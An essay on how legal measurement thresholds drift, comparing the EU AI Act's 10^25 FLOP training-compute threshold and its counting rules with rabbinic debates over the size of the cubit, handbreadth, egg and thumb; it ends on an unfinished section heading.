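# Defining a legal threshold that does not drift with its measuring tool, from the rabbinic handbreadth to AI training compute

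## The parts of a legal threshold and the ways it can drift

A legal threshold is the value of a measured quantity at which a legal duty begins or ends, such as a speed limit or the blood-alcohol level at which driving becomes an offence. Legislatures seldom change these numbers, but a number's effect can change when the police buy a new instrument, when officials start to include something they used to leave out, or when the quantity stops reflecting what the lawmaker cared about. The problem is acute in both rabbinic law and AI law. Rabbinic law states many of its limits in handbreadths and cubits, units that come from the human hand and forearm. AI law states some of its limits as the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to make a model.

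The best-known AI threshold is in the EU's AI Act. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, explains that the Act presumes a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so may pose systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

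The same model can fall under or over the line depending on how its training compute is counted. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion adjustable numbers, 49 billion of them active at any one moment, that learned from 33 trillion pieces of text. A common rule of thumb multiplies six by the active numbers and by the pieces of text, which gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, three percent under the line. But that covers only the first of several stages of training. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, put later training at about 1% of the first stage in the usual case, which would bring the total to 9.8 × 10^24, still under. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that later training took about 20% of the whole budget for an earlier DeepSeek model, R1. At that share, V4-Pro's total would be 1.2 × 10^25, and the duties would apply. Using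 all 1.6 trillion numbers in the rule of thumb, instead of only the active ones, would give 3.2 × 10^26, more than thirty times the limit.

A builder who measures with his own arm has the same difficulty. Rabbinic law limits the height of a sukkah, the booth in which Jews live during an autumn festival, to 20 cubits, and a cubit is the distance from the elbow to the fingertip. The limit is 8.8 metres for a builder whose cubit is 44 centimetres and 9.6 metres for one whose cubit is 48 centimetres. A roof 9.2 metres up would therefore be lawful only if the builder with the longer arm measured it.

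### The parts of a threshold

Seven things determine what a threshold does, and a statute usually states only a few of them. The EU's AI Act gives the number, the unit and the quantity. Most of the rest is in an explanatory recital and in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).

| Part | What it settles | The EU's compute threshold |
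|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the lawmaker wants to catch | Models at least as capable as the most advanced ones |
| Quantity | What stands in for the purpose | Cumulative computation in training |
| Unit | What one of the quantity is | One FLOP |
| Measuring procedure | How to get the figure | The developer's choice, for example from chip use or from the model's design |
| Inclusion rules | What goes into the total | Fine-tuning is in; safety testing is out |
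| Tolerance | How wrong the figure may be | 30% of the reported estimate |
| Number | Where the duty begins | More than 10^25 |

Public argument tends to focus on the number in the last row. Erben and colleagues themselves recommended raising it to 10^26, arguing that the present one catches too many models. But the difficulty in the DeepSeek case comes from the inclusion rules, and the difficulty in the builder's case comes from the unit and the procedure. Changing the number would resolve neither, and both would recur for anyone close to the new threshold.

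The European Commission allows a tolerance in estimates, accepting any method as long as the developer judges the result accurate to within 30%. If a developer honestly estimates 9.7 × 10^24, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.8 × 10^24 to 1.26 × 10^25, but the legal consequence changes at a single point in that range. To be sure of staying below the limit, a developer would need a guard band, which is a margin between the measured value and the limit, and would have to aim for an estimate of about 7.6 × 10^24.

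A law has an operational definition when its measuring procedure, including the rules on what to include, is complete enough that two competent people get the same figure. Such a definition fixes a quantity by the steps taken to measure it, an idea that goes back to the physicist Percy Bridgman. "Twenty cubits" and "10^25 operations" are not operational definitions by themselves, because they don't specify those steps.

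### Tool drift, counting-rule drift and proxy drift

In tool drift, the same thing yields a different number because the instrument or the method has changed. A man's new bathroom scale might read two kilos higher than his old one on the same morning. Similarly, if a town measures cubits by its builder's forearm and replaces a tall builder with a short one, the same wall will measure more cubits.

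Counting-rule drift has the same outward effect, but it comes from a change in the rules on what to include, or in how people read them. For example, if an airline starts weighing the handbag together with the suitcase, luggage that was within the limit last year can now exceed it.

In proxy drift, the number is correct and the rules are stable, but the number no longer tracks what the law is meant to regulate. For example, if a parent keeps giving a child two spoonfuls of cough syrup after the manufacturer has doubled its strength, the child gets twice as much of the drug.

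From outside, it can be hard to tell whether a measurement problem lies in the tool or in the rule. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research group that tracks AI development, gives an example. Chips often carry out a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one instruction. Some programs that count a model's operations treat this as one FLOP, whereas chip makers' specifications usually treat it as two. A developer who switches programs could therefore see the total halve because the two programs follow different conventions about what one operation is. The developer would probably blame the tool, but a legislature could settle the convention in a sentence.

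*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists three assumptions behind a compute threshold: that compute can be reliably measured or reported, that the threshold separates riskier models from less risky ones, and that it stays useful as the field advances. These assumptions line up fairly well with the kinds of drift. Tool drift and counting-rule drift undermine the first, and proxy drift undermines the third. The second can fail on the day the law comes into force, in which case the fault is a bad choice of quantity rather than drift. The paper also observes that neither the EU nor the US has set up an independent technical means of checking the figures developers report, so drift in the measurement could go on for some time before a regulator noticed it.

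It is also not drift when the lawmaker changes the number. An amendment, unlike drift, is public and has a date. Under the AI Act, the Commission is to amend the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the Commission had not committed to an amendment, although experts and several governments had asked for one.

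### What there is to count in AI training

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it. Training runs a lot of data through the model and adjusts the parameters in small steps to improve its output. For a language model, the data is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Training on each token takes two rounds of arithmetic. In the forward pass, the model predicts what comes next. Each active parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so this pass takes about two FLOP per parameter. The backward pass then calculates how to change each parameter to reduce the error. This takes two calculations for each layer, one for the layer's own parameters and one to pass the error to the layer before. Epoch AI estimates that each calculation takes about as much compute as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds about four FLOP per parameter.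 The total is the six in the rule of thumb.

The rule suits models in which every parameter works on every token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is instead a "mixture of experts". In most of its layers, a routing mechanism picks six of 384 specialised blocks for each token, and one further block is always used. As a result, only 49 billion of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters are active for any given token, and applying the rule to the total would make the compute estimate about thirty times too high.

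Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict text in general. Developers then train it further on chosen examples and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring method rates the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Most of the computation can go into the attempts. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to produce one move and about 10^11 to learn from it, so a rule that counted only the learning would miss more than 99% of the computation. In DeepSeek-V4's later training, DeepSeek-AI first trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them. Whether the specialists' training counts toward the final model's total depends on the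 inclusion rules.

Running the finished model for users, which engineers call inference, also takes computation, often a great deal. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing compute thresholds and found that all of them count training and none attaches a duty to inference.

Operations also differ in numeric precision, the number of bits a computer uses to store each number in a calculation, for example 16, 8 or 4. With fewer bits, the arithmetic is coarser and the chip is usually faster. In a sample of machine-learning papers from 2021, Epoch AI found that the chips in use had an average peak speed of 6.5 × 10^13 operations per second at 32 bits and 3.7 × 10^14 at 16 bits, though an operation at either precision counts as one FLOP.

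Those last figures are rates, which people often confuse with totals. FLOP is an amount, like kilometres, while FLOP/s is a speed, like kilometres per hour. Heim and Koessler give the example of an NVIDIA A100, a common AI chip, which at its peak performs 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in a week would take about 53,000 of these chips running at full speed. In practice it takes more, because chips in real training runs achieve only part of their peak speed, a share known as utilisation. The abbreviation "FLOPS" is ambiguous, since some writers use it as a plural and others to mean "per second". Even *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a policy paper on where to set such limits, describes compute thresholds in operations per second. If the EU's threshold were read that way, no developer would reach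 it, because doing so would take some 32 billion A100s running at once. A law can still have good reason to use both quantities. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set one threshold of 10^26 operations for training a model and another of 10^20 operations per second for owning a cluster of computers.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

For a lawmaker worried about dangerous capability, counting additions and multiplications is an indirect way to find it. Heim and Koessler gave the fullest defence of this measure in 2024, when the US and EU thresholds were new.

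Much of their case rests on timing, because nobody can test the abilities of a model that does not exist yet, but a developer can estimate the computation while planning the run. Erben and colleagues think that developers will typically know whether they will cross the threshold one to three weeks before the main pretraining begins. Computation on this scale is also expensive, so a high threshold applies to rich companies and spares universities and small firms. Outsiders, such as the cloud company that rents out the chips, also have evidence of how much computation was used, so they can check a declared figure without seeing the developer's secrets.

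Compute matters here only because it is related to capability. The evidence for this relationship comes from scaling laws, the observed pattern that models trained with more compute make smaller errors in predicting text. Erben and colleagues reproduce a plot of 231 language models that shows the trend clearly. The argument is then that smaller errors tend to go with greater abilities, and greater abilities with greater potential for harm, both through misuse and because more people come to rely on the model. Each step in this argument is weaker than the one before. Compute predicts average performance across many tasks fairly well, but it is a poor predictor of performance on any particular task.

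Heim and Koessler accepted this, and wanted the number used only as a first filter, to decide which models a regulator should look at. Tests of the model itself would then determine what the developer must do. The AI Act comes close to that design, since crossing the line creates a presumption that the developer may contest, and the Commission can also designate a model that falls below it. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the Commission's guidelines describe training compute as the most suitable approach at present, but an imperfect proxy that it may replace. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, had objected in 2024 that such thresholds might soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler answered that more efficient methods would weaken the link between compute and risk gradually. A year later Erben and colleagues, including Heim, wrote that the link between pretraining compute and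 capability had already weakened.

The DeepSeek case shows that measurement matters more than Heim and Koessler thought. They acknowledged that no standard method existed for counting a model's training compute, but thought the exact details "not critical" because the computation in the largest runs was growing about fourfold every year. They were right about developers at the frontier, because a run several times over the threshold stays over it under any sensible count. But the details do matter for developers close to the threshold, and by mid-2025 there were many of those. Epoch AI had by then identified 33 models that it estimated at 10^25 FLOP or more, and another 22 that it believed to be below but could not confidently rule out. One of the 33, Inflection-2, had a reported figure of 1.0 × 10^25. The Act applies above 10^25, so whether it covers that model depends on how the figure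 was rounded.

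## How rabbinic law fixed the handbreadth and the cubit

Rabbinic law measures a sukkah in standard cubits, so the builder with a roof 9.2 metres up cannot use his own forearm to check its height. A cubit is normally six handbreadths, and a handbreadth is four fingerbreadths. The rules come from the Mishnah, a law code of about 200 CE, and from the Babylonian Talmud, which records later rabbis' arguments about it. The main arguments about the cubit's length are in Eruvin, the tractate on carrying and walking on the Sabbath.

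### Where the clenched fist comes from

Modern encyclopedia articles sometimes say that the rabbis of the second century specified a middle-sized cubit of six handbreadths, each the width of a clenched hand, because the cubit varied between countries and ages. But the rabbis don't give that reason in the main passages where they define the cubit, and it looks like an inference by later scholars.

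The "middle-sized" cubit comes from a line in Kelim (also spelled Keilim), the Mishnah's tractate on vessels: "The cubit of which they spoke is one of medium size." The fifteenth-century rabbi Obadiah of Bertinoro, whose commentary appears in the online edition *Mishnayos Keilim Perek 17 Mishnah 9*, explains that this cubit of six handbreadths lies between a shorter one of five handbreadths and a longer one of six handbreadths and a finger. The rabbis in a Talmudic discussion, translated by the online library Sefaria, read the word the same way. They ask whether a "medium" cubit implies a longer one, and answer by pointing to two measuring rods in the Temple. "Medium" therefore meant the middle one of several official lengths, not an average over countries.

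The rabbis knew that some measures vary by country. Abramowitz, in *Keilim 17:6-7*, summarises Rabbi Judah's ruling that the largest fig of the land of Israel equals the average fig of other lands, but the ruling concerns only figs. The old *Jewish Encyclopedia*, in an entry that Bible Portal reproduces, gives a simpler reason for having a standard, namely that measures taken from the body differ from person to person.

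In *The System of Length Measures in the Period of the Mishnah* (2013, in Hebrew), the historian of language Arye Olman found the handbreadth used as a unit of length eight times in the Hebrew Bible and almost 600 times in the rabbinic works of the Mishnah's period. Some of that increase must come from the subject matter, since law codes contain more measurements than stories do. He also found that the biblical units did not form a system, whereas the rabbinic ones had fixed ratios: four fingers to a handbreadth, six handbreadths to a cubit, 2,000 cubits to a mil and four mils to a parasang. Olman connects this to a busier economy, with more building and travel. Fixed ratios carry an error in one unit over to the others, so a finger that is 5% too wide makes the mil 5% too long.

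Eruvin gives little support for the clenched fist either. Rava, a fourth-century Babylonian rabbi, calls some cubits "laughing" and others "sad", which Sefaria explains as cubits measured in handbreadths with the fingers spread apart or held together, respectively. Yair Tarshansky's *The Measure of Rabbi Chaim Naeh* (2021), a Hebrew article on rabbinic units, defines the handbreadth as the width of a clenched hand, but its measuring instructions describe four fingers pressed together and measured across their base knuckles. JTA's *Google's Talmudic calculator* describes a fist measured from the bottom of the little finger to the top of the index finger. The fist seems to be a convenient modern way of describing Rava's "sad" hand, with its fingers together.

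### Five handbreadths or six

On the Sabbath, Jewish law restricts carrying things between private and public space. Households that share an alleyway may carry in it if they mark off its entrance, for example with a beam across the top. If the beam is more than 20 cubits up, they must lower it.

The rabbis in Eruvin settle what the measurement includes before they discuss how long a cubit is. Rava counts only the open space under the beam. Rav Shimi bar Rav Ashi objects with an early text that instructs the householder to place the beam "from the edge of twenty cubits and below", which suggests that the whole beam must fit within the limit. A beam one handbreadth thick with its underside at exactly 20 cubits is lawful under Rava's rule but too high under that reading. The discussion ends in Rava's favour.

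Abaye, Rava's contemporary and regular opponent, then reports a ruling by the older Rav Naḥman that the cubit has five handbreadths for a sukkah or an alleyway and six for the laws on mixed planting. An alleyway beam may be at most 20 cubits high, so its limit under this ruling is 100 handbreadths, whereas a six-handbreadth cubit would allow 120. With a handbreadth of 8 centimetres, the two limits are 8 metres and 9.6 metres. The households must therefore lower a beam at 110 handbreadths, though it could stay under a six-handbreadth cubit.

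The short cubit is stricter here, but in a vineyard it would be more lenient. The Torah forbids sowing other crops among vines. If the middle of a vineyard has died, the owner may sow there only if the bare patch is at least 16 cubits across, and he must still leave four cubits free beside the vines. A patch 90 handbreadths across would be wide enough if measured in short cubits, which make it 18 cubits, but not in long ones, which make it 15.

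The reason is that a short unit makes everything measure more. This makes a maximum harder to respect and a minimum easier to reach. The limits that come up in Eruvin fall on both sides:

| Limit | Stricter cubit | Strict reading, in handbreadths | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleyway beam: at most 20 cubits high | Five | 100 | 120 |
| Breach in an alleyway: at most 10 cubits wide | Five | 50 | 60 |
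| Alleyway: at least 4 cubits long | Six | 24 | 20 |
| Sukkah: at least 4 cubits each way | Six | 24 | 20 |
| Bare patch in a vineyard: at least 16 cubits | Six | 96 | 80 |
| Strip between vines and fence: at least 12 cubits | Six | 72 | 60 |

For a developer who wants to avoid the EU's duties, the 10^25 threshold is an upper limit, like the height limit for the alleyway beam, so erring on the strict side means counting too many operations.

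The table also shows a problem with Abaye's report, which assigns one cubit to each subject even though alleyway law and sukkah law each contain both maximums and minimums. The Talmud's editors raise this problem for each subject and give two answers every time. One is that Rav Naḥman followed an authority who did not accept the awkward limit. Some rabbis, for instance, required an alleyway to be only four handbreadths long, and some accepted any sukkah that could hold a person's head, most of his body and his table. The other answer is that Rav Naḥman was speaking of "most cubits" and that the exceptions take whichever cubit is stricter, in which case strictness, rather than the subject of the law, would determine which cubit applies.

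Rava gives a different version of the same teacher's ruling, in which every cubit has six handbreadths, but people measure mixed planting with the fingers apart, and alleyways and sukkahs with the fingers together. As in Abaye's version, each measure is the stricter choice, since a loose hand makes the vineyard's minimum longer and a tight hand makes the beam's maximum lower. Rava allows the beam to be 120 tight handbreadths up, well above Abaye's limit. Abaye's two cubits differ by a sixth of the longer one. To match that, a tight hand would have to be a sixth narrower than a loose one, and neither rabbi says how much narrower it is.

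The editors test both versions against an older teaching that gives all cubits six handbreadths, "provided that they are not precisely a cubit". This suits Rava, who can take the inexactness to mean loose and tight hands, but it is awkward for Abaye. In the same teaching, however, Rabban Shimon ben Gamliel gives six handbreadths only to the cubits for mixed planting, and Abaye can say that he follows Rabban Shimon. Rava reads Rabban Shimon as only warning people not to measure a vineyard with a tight hand. The objection to this reading is that Rabban Shimon would have no reason to mention six handbreadths unless some other cubit had five. Rava's side replies that parts of the Temple altar did use a cubit of five, as everyone agreed on the basis of a verse in Ezekiel.

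The discussion does not settle the question. Maimonides, whose twelfth-century code became one of the most influential in Jewish law, sided with Rava. According to OU Torah's *753. The Size of Various Measurements*, he set every cubit for Sabbath law, sukkahs and mixed planting at six handbreadths, pressed together or spaced apart, whichever is stricter. He decided this separately for each limit, so the length of an alleyway is measured in spaced handbreadths and the height of its beam in pressed ones.

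### Strictness as a rule for doubt

Abaye and Rava may each be reporting which cubit belongs to which law, since neither says he is unsure how long a cubit is. Later rabbis, however, explicitly used strictness as a rule for cases of doubt. Tarshansky quotes a medieval responsum (a written answer to a legal question) on the size of a ritual bath, in which Simeon ben Zemah Duran advised being strict in matters of Torah law when two measures disagree.

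This rule gives a decision without establishing which measure is correct. Suppose an alleyway is 22 handbreadths long and its beam is 110 handbreadths high. The beam is too high only by the short cubit, and the alleyway is too short only by the long one. Someone who is strict on each point finds both defects, although no single cubit could produce both. Someone who picks one cubit because it seems cautious and uses it everywhere will therefore be lenient about half the time.

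Strictness also forbids some things that are in fact lawful. A legislature that thought its rule forbade too much could change the number, as the European Commission may do with the compute threshold. The rabbis had less freedom. Rav, a founder of Talmudic study in Babylonia, taught that God gave the measures for the commandments to Moses at Sinai, and the Talmud's editors add that a verse in Deuteronomy already hints at them. No later court can amend a number with that origin, so a cautious court can adjust only the unit or the way people measure. That may be part of why so much of the argument is about the hand.

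### Whose arm counts

For one law, the rabbis did let each person use his own arm. According to the majority opinion, someone asleep on the road when the Sabbath begins has not chosen a place to spend it, so he may walk only four cubits from where he is. The rabbis derive this limit from the instruction in Exodus that everyone should "remain" in his place. A person's body takes up three cubits, and the fourth is for stretching out the hands and feet or, in Rabbi Judah's view, for moving an object from under the feet to under the head.

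Eruvin 48a, also in Sefaria, tells how Rav Mesharshiya sent his son to ask Rav Pappa whether these cubits are a person's own or the standard ones. If Rav Pappa said standard, the son was to ask what happens to Og, the biblical giant and king of Bashan. If he said a person's own, the son was to ask why the Mishnah left them out of its list of measures that vary with the individual. That list, which All Daf's *Keilim 17:10-11* summarises, includes the priest's handful of flour for an offering and the cheekful of drink that breaks the fast on Yom Kippur.

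Rav Pappa replied that if they were so exact about everything, they would never learn anything, but he still answered. Each person gets four cubits measured by his own forearm. The Mishnah could not state this as a rule for everyone because a person whose limbs are small for his body gets standard cubits instead.

The four cubits are measured by a person's own forearm because they are meant to give his body room, and forearm length is usually a good guide to body size. A giant 3.4 metres tall would not fit into four standard cubits of 48 centimetres, which come to 1.92 metres, but with a forearm of 96 centimetres he would get 3.84 metres. A man 1.70 metres tall with a forearm of only 35 centimetres would get 1.40 metres by his own arm and could not lie down in it. Rav Pappa gives him the standard cubit because his forearm is a poor guide to the room he needs. The limit on an alleyway beam,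 by contrast, applies to a structure that several households share, so there is no reason to measure it by one person's forearm rather than another's.

### The Temple's measuring rods

The craftsmen of the Temple in Jerusalem had a more fixed standard than an arm. The same passage of Kelim that calls the cubit medium describes two standard cubits in a chamber called Shushan Habirah, which Bertinoro places over the eastern gate of the courtyard. The one in the north-eastern corner was half a fingerbreadth longer than the cubit of Moses, and the one in the south-eastern corner was a full fingerbreadth longer. Craftsmen took orders by the smaller cubit and delivered the work by the larger, "so that they might not be guilty of any possible trespassing of Temple property".

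The offence was benefiting from Temple property. A craftsman who was paid for ten cubits of wall and built slightly less would have kept sacred money for work he had not done, even if the shortfall was an honest mistake. Measuring the finished work with a longer rod made that unlikely. The difference between the rods served as a safety margin, now called a guard band, which the craftsman covered with extra work.

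The Mishnah, read on its own, seems to use one rod for orders and the other for deliveries, which makes the margin half a finger. But according to Bertinoro, the Temple treasurer placed every order in cubits of Moses, and both rods were for deliveries. Builders had to meet the longer rod, while goldsmiths and silversmiths had to meet only the shorter one, because their work was costly and the Temple did not want them to lose so much. A cubit of six handbreadths has 24 fingers, so the builders' margin of one finger was about 4% and the smiths' margin of half a finger was about 2%. A builder with an order for 24 cubits of Moses would deliver 25.

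On Bertinoro's reading, whoever set the margins weighed the risk of a shortfall against the cost of preventing it, as engineers do today when they choose a guard band. But a margin of 4% covers only small errors, such as a badly placed mark or an uneven edge. It would not cover the 9% difference between forearms of 44 and 48 centimetres, let alone the 30% error that the European Commission accepts in compute estimates. The margin could be small because the rods had already removed the differences between arms.

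### The average egg

The rabbis also took many measures from food, and rods could not be used to set these. For example, food can pass on ritual impurity only if there is at least a medium egg's bulk of it. *Mishnayos Keilim Perek 17 Mishnah 6* gives Rabbi Judah's method for finding that volume, which is to put the largest egg and the smallest egg into water and halve the amount they displace. Bertinoro adds that the eggs should go into a full cup, so that the overflow can be collected and halved.

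This is nearly an operational definition. Displacement measures the volume of an irregular object well, and two people who start with the same two eggs should get almost the same answer. Rabbi Yose objected to how the eggs are chosen, asking who could tell him which is the largest and which the smallest. Bertinoro explains that there may always be a larger or smaller egg somewhere. Rabbi Yose concluded that everything depends on the observer's estimate, and Bertinoro reports that the law follows this view.

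Rabbi Judah's method uses only the largest and smallest eggs, which strengthens the objection. If the largest egg in a village is 70 cubic centimetres and the smallest is 40, the medium egg is 55. Adding one egg of 80 raises the medium to 60, although the other eggs haven't changed. Someone who picks an ordinary-looking egg would probably come closer to the typical size with less work. But two observers may pick different eggs, and Rabbi Yose offers no way to decide between them. Averaging many eggs would reduce both problems, though someone would still have to decide which hens to collect from.

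For other foods, the rabbis narrowed the choice by naming a variety. In *Mishnayos Keilim Perek 17 Mishnah 8*, the medium olive is the *egori*, the barleycorn is the *midbarit* and the lentil is the Egyptian one. This rules out differences between varieties, but olives of the same variety still vary in size, and the definition is useful only while people can recognise the variety.

### What a fixed posture leaves open

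Requiring the fingers to be held together makes the handbreadth more consistent, roughly as naming a variety does for the olive. A man who measures the same wall once with loose fingers and once with tight ones gets two different numbers. Under the rule, he should get about the same number each time, but a neighbour who follows it just as carefully can get a different one because his hand is a different size.

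Modern measurements indicate how much difference remains. The Times of Israel's *Archaeology Tefah unit used in sukka building for Feast of Tabernacles*, a report on research into ancient storage jars, puts the average handbreadth of men measured by the US Army at 8.67 centimetres, plus or minus 0.48. If the second figure is a standard deviation, as is usual, about two thirds of these men have hands between 8.2 and 9.2 centimetres wide. Rava's limit of 120 handbreadths would be 10.4 metres for the average man, 9.8 metres for a man at the bottom of that range and 11 metres for one at the top.

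Abaye's cubit is less vulnerable to this, if we treat six average handbreadths as the true cubit. A builder who limits himself to 100 of his own handbreadths will exceed 10.4 metres only if his hand is at least 20% wider than average, and very few men have hands that wide. Rava's cubit, which Maimonides adopted, has no comparable margin. A builder whose hand is one standard deviation wider than average would put the beam more than half a metre too high, even with his fingers in exactly the right position.

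Using an average hand raises the same question that Rabbi Yose asked about eggs. Tarshansky describes the work of his grandfather, the physicist Avraham Yehuda Greenfield, who measured dozens of people to recover the ancient units. Greenfield looked especially for farmers, garage workers and others who worked with their hands, because he thought they would most resemble the people of the rabbis' time. The average tight handbreadth in Tarshansky's account is 7.8 centimetres, almost a centimetre less than the army's. The gap may come partly from measuring at a different place on the hand and partly from the choice of people. At 7.8 centimetres, the beam's limit is 9.4 metres, a metre lower than with the soldiers' hands. OU Torah's *441. The Size of Various Measurements* reports that Maimonides also defined the average thumb by the width of seven average barleycorns, which gave later rabbis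 a second way to find the handbreadth and a second average to choose.

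## What happened when two definitions of the handbreadth disagreed

The rabbis had several ways to find a handbreadth without measuring a whole hand. In a Talmudic passage translated in Hadran's *Menachot 41*, Rav Pappa defines the Torah's handbreadth as four widths of the thumb, five of the middle finger or six of the little finger. If the handbreadth is 8 centimetres, those fingers are 2, 1.6 and 1.33 centimetres wide. Maimonides defines the thumb's width as the width of seven barleycorns, and OU Torah gives an alternative definition, the length of two grains spaced apart. The two barleycorn definitions agree only if a grain is roughly three and a half times as long as it is wide.

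Having several definitions is useful because a person who doubts the width of his thumb can check it against barley. But Rav Pappa and Maimonides don't explain in these passages what to do if two definitions disagree. In the eighteenth century, a rabbi in Prague found that two of the definitions differed by a factor of two.

### From thumbs to eggs

Jewish law also sets minimum volumes, which the rabbis of the Talmud gave in both thumbs and eggs. *Talmudic Metrology III* (Ajdler, 2009) derives the relation between the two. A ritual bath must hold 40 *seah* of water, which the rabbis equated with three cubic cubits. A cubit is 24 thumbs, so the bath holds 3 × 24³ = 41,472 cubic thumbs. Forty seah are also 3,840 *revi'it*, the measure that sets the size of the Passover wine cup, so a revi'it is 10.8 cubic thumbs. Another Talmudic passage puts the seah at 144 eggs, which makes a revi'it one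 and a half eggs. One egg should therefore have a volume of 7.2 cubic thumbs.

With that figure, anyone with an average egg can calculate a handbreadth. An egg of 50 cubic centimetres gives a thumb width of 1.91 centimetres and a handbreadth of 7.6 centimetres. Because the thumb width is proportional to the cube root of the egg's volume, an egg with twice the volume gives a thumb only 26% wider.

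Ajdler thinks people in Talmudic times seldom needed eggs for this, because they knew the Jewish measures through the Roman ones. The geonim, who led the Babylonian academies in the early Middle Ages, no longer knew the Roman units, so they used eggs instead. They weighed the water that an average egg displaced and derived the other volumes from the result.

### Landau's box

Ezekiel Landau, the rabbi in Prague, based his test on a rule about dough. Anyone who makes dough with at least 43.2 eggs' volume of flour must set aside a portion. In a passage in Sefaria's *Measuring Mitzvot*, Maimonides expresses this threshold as a cube with sides of 6 7/9 thumbs.

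Landau describes his measurements in his commentary on the tractate Pesachim, whose Hebrew text Stack Exchange reproduces. An earlier rabbi, Yom-Tov Lipmann Heller, had measured the 43.2 eggs as one old Prague pint, and Landau's own measurement was a little lower. He then built a box with sides of 6 7/9 thumbs, and it held slightly more than two pints.

He believed that both measures came from Sinai, so they must once have agreed. He reasoned that either thumbs had grown since the time of the Mishnah or eggs had shrunk. He concluded that eggs had shrunk, because it was "known" that the generations decline, so a modern thumb could not be larger than an ancient one.

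This changed how much matzah, the unleavened bread, people had to eat on Passover night. The minimum is an olive's bulk, which was usually taken as half an egg, and Landau now required a whole one. He was more careful with dough, because a larger threshold would have released some bakers from their duty to set a portion aside. He told anyone with one pint of flour to set the portion aside as before, but to say the blessing only from slightly more than two pints.

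### Which standard moved

Landau's measurements show that an egg in the Prague of his day was not 7.2 of his cubic thumbs in volume, as the Talmudic conversion requires, but we can't tell from them whether the thumb, the egg or both had changed. Suppose his thumb was 2.4 centimetres wide and his eggs were 50 cubic centimetres. The conversion would hold if the ancient thumb was also 2.4 centimetres and the egg was 100 cubic centimetres, or if the egg was also 50 and the thumb was 1.9. It would also hold for pairs in between, such as 2.14 and 70. Metrologists had the same problem when the masses of the standard kilogram and its copies diverged.

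Without the belief that generations decline, the thumb seems at least as likely as the egg to explain the mismatch. Thumbs would have had to grow about a quarter wider, whereas eggs would have had to lose half their volume. Measuring error also matters more for thumbs, because someone who measures his thumb 10% too wide will build a box whose volume is a third too large. The mismatch may not come from a change over time, either. Simeon ben Zemah Duran noticed it long before Landau, when he compared ritual baths with eggs, and he supposed that eggs differ from place to place.

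Israel Meir Kagan, an influential authority of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, tried to decide between thumbs and eggs using a third measure, the capacity of the human mouth. dafyomi.co.il's *Must We Be Concerned Lest Shi'urim Changed?* summarises his argument. A Talmudic discussion of the Yom Kippur fast seems to imply that a man with both cheeks full holds more than a revi'it. If Landau was right, a revi'it is three modern eggs. Kagan tested many average men and found that the largest mouthful was two eggs, so he concluded that eggs had not shrunk much. But the test depends on how one reads the Talmud. Ajdler points to a medieval commentator, Isaiah of Trani, who held that a mouthful is less than a revi'it. If so, Kagan's result is no objection to Landau.

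*Mishneh Halachos*, a modern collection of rulings, uses the priest's hand in a similar way. A priest whose hand could not hold two olives' bulk of flour was unfit to serve in the Temple. If an olive's bulk were that of a whole modern egg, almost no one today would qualify. *Mishneh Halachos* suggests that the measure refers to the bone of the thumb, and that people now have fatter thumbs because they eat well.

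Ancient eggs are better evidence than either. In the Hebrew study *Egg Measurement in the Light of Ancient Reality*, Zohar Amar (2022) collected 15 of them from excavations in Israel and abroad. A colleague used software for broken pottery to reconstruct one egg from four pieces of shell found in Jerusalem's City of David. It was 51 millimetres long and 41 wide, with a volume of about 45 cubic centimetres. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Archaeological study sheds light on the size of talmudic Passover eggs*, Amar found an average of 40 to 44 cubic centimetres in every period, with growth only since the mid-twentieth century, when farmers began to breed hens for their eggs. He had to take some dimensions from photographs, with a possible error of one or two millimetres. That error is far too small to support Landau, because an egg of 100 cubic centimetres with the same proportions as the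 City of David egg would be 67 millimetres long.

If eggs did not shrink, either thumbs grew or someone misread the rules. Avraham Greenfield, the physicist who measured workers' hands, proposed that the "width" of a thumb means its thickness from nail to pad. Hirhurim's *Measure for Measure* (2007) quotes a summary in which this reading halves the thumb-width and so removes the contradiction. That arithmetic must be wrong, since halving a length divides the volume by eight. To halve the volume, the thickness needs to be only about a fifth less than the width, which is easier to believe.

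Ajdler prefers a solution published in 1887 by a scholar called Bornstein, who read the 144 eggs in a seah as the number that fit into a box of that size, gaps included. Ajdler calculates that an egg fills only 52% of the smallest rectangular box around it, so a seah would hold the liquid volume of about 275 eggs. This almost removes the factor of two without assuming that thumbs or eggs have changed size. But the calculation gives each egg its own compartment, and loose eggs settle into each other's gaps. If they pack about as well as loose balls, which fill some 64% of a box, the gaps explain a factor of only 1.6. The rabbis also knew how to find an egg's true volume, since Rabbi Judah's method for the medium egg used displaced water. Bornstein's reading is possible, but it probably explains only part of the discrepancy.

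### Eight centimetres or 9.6

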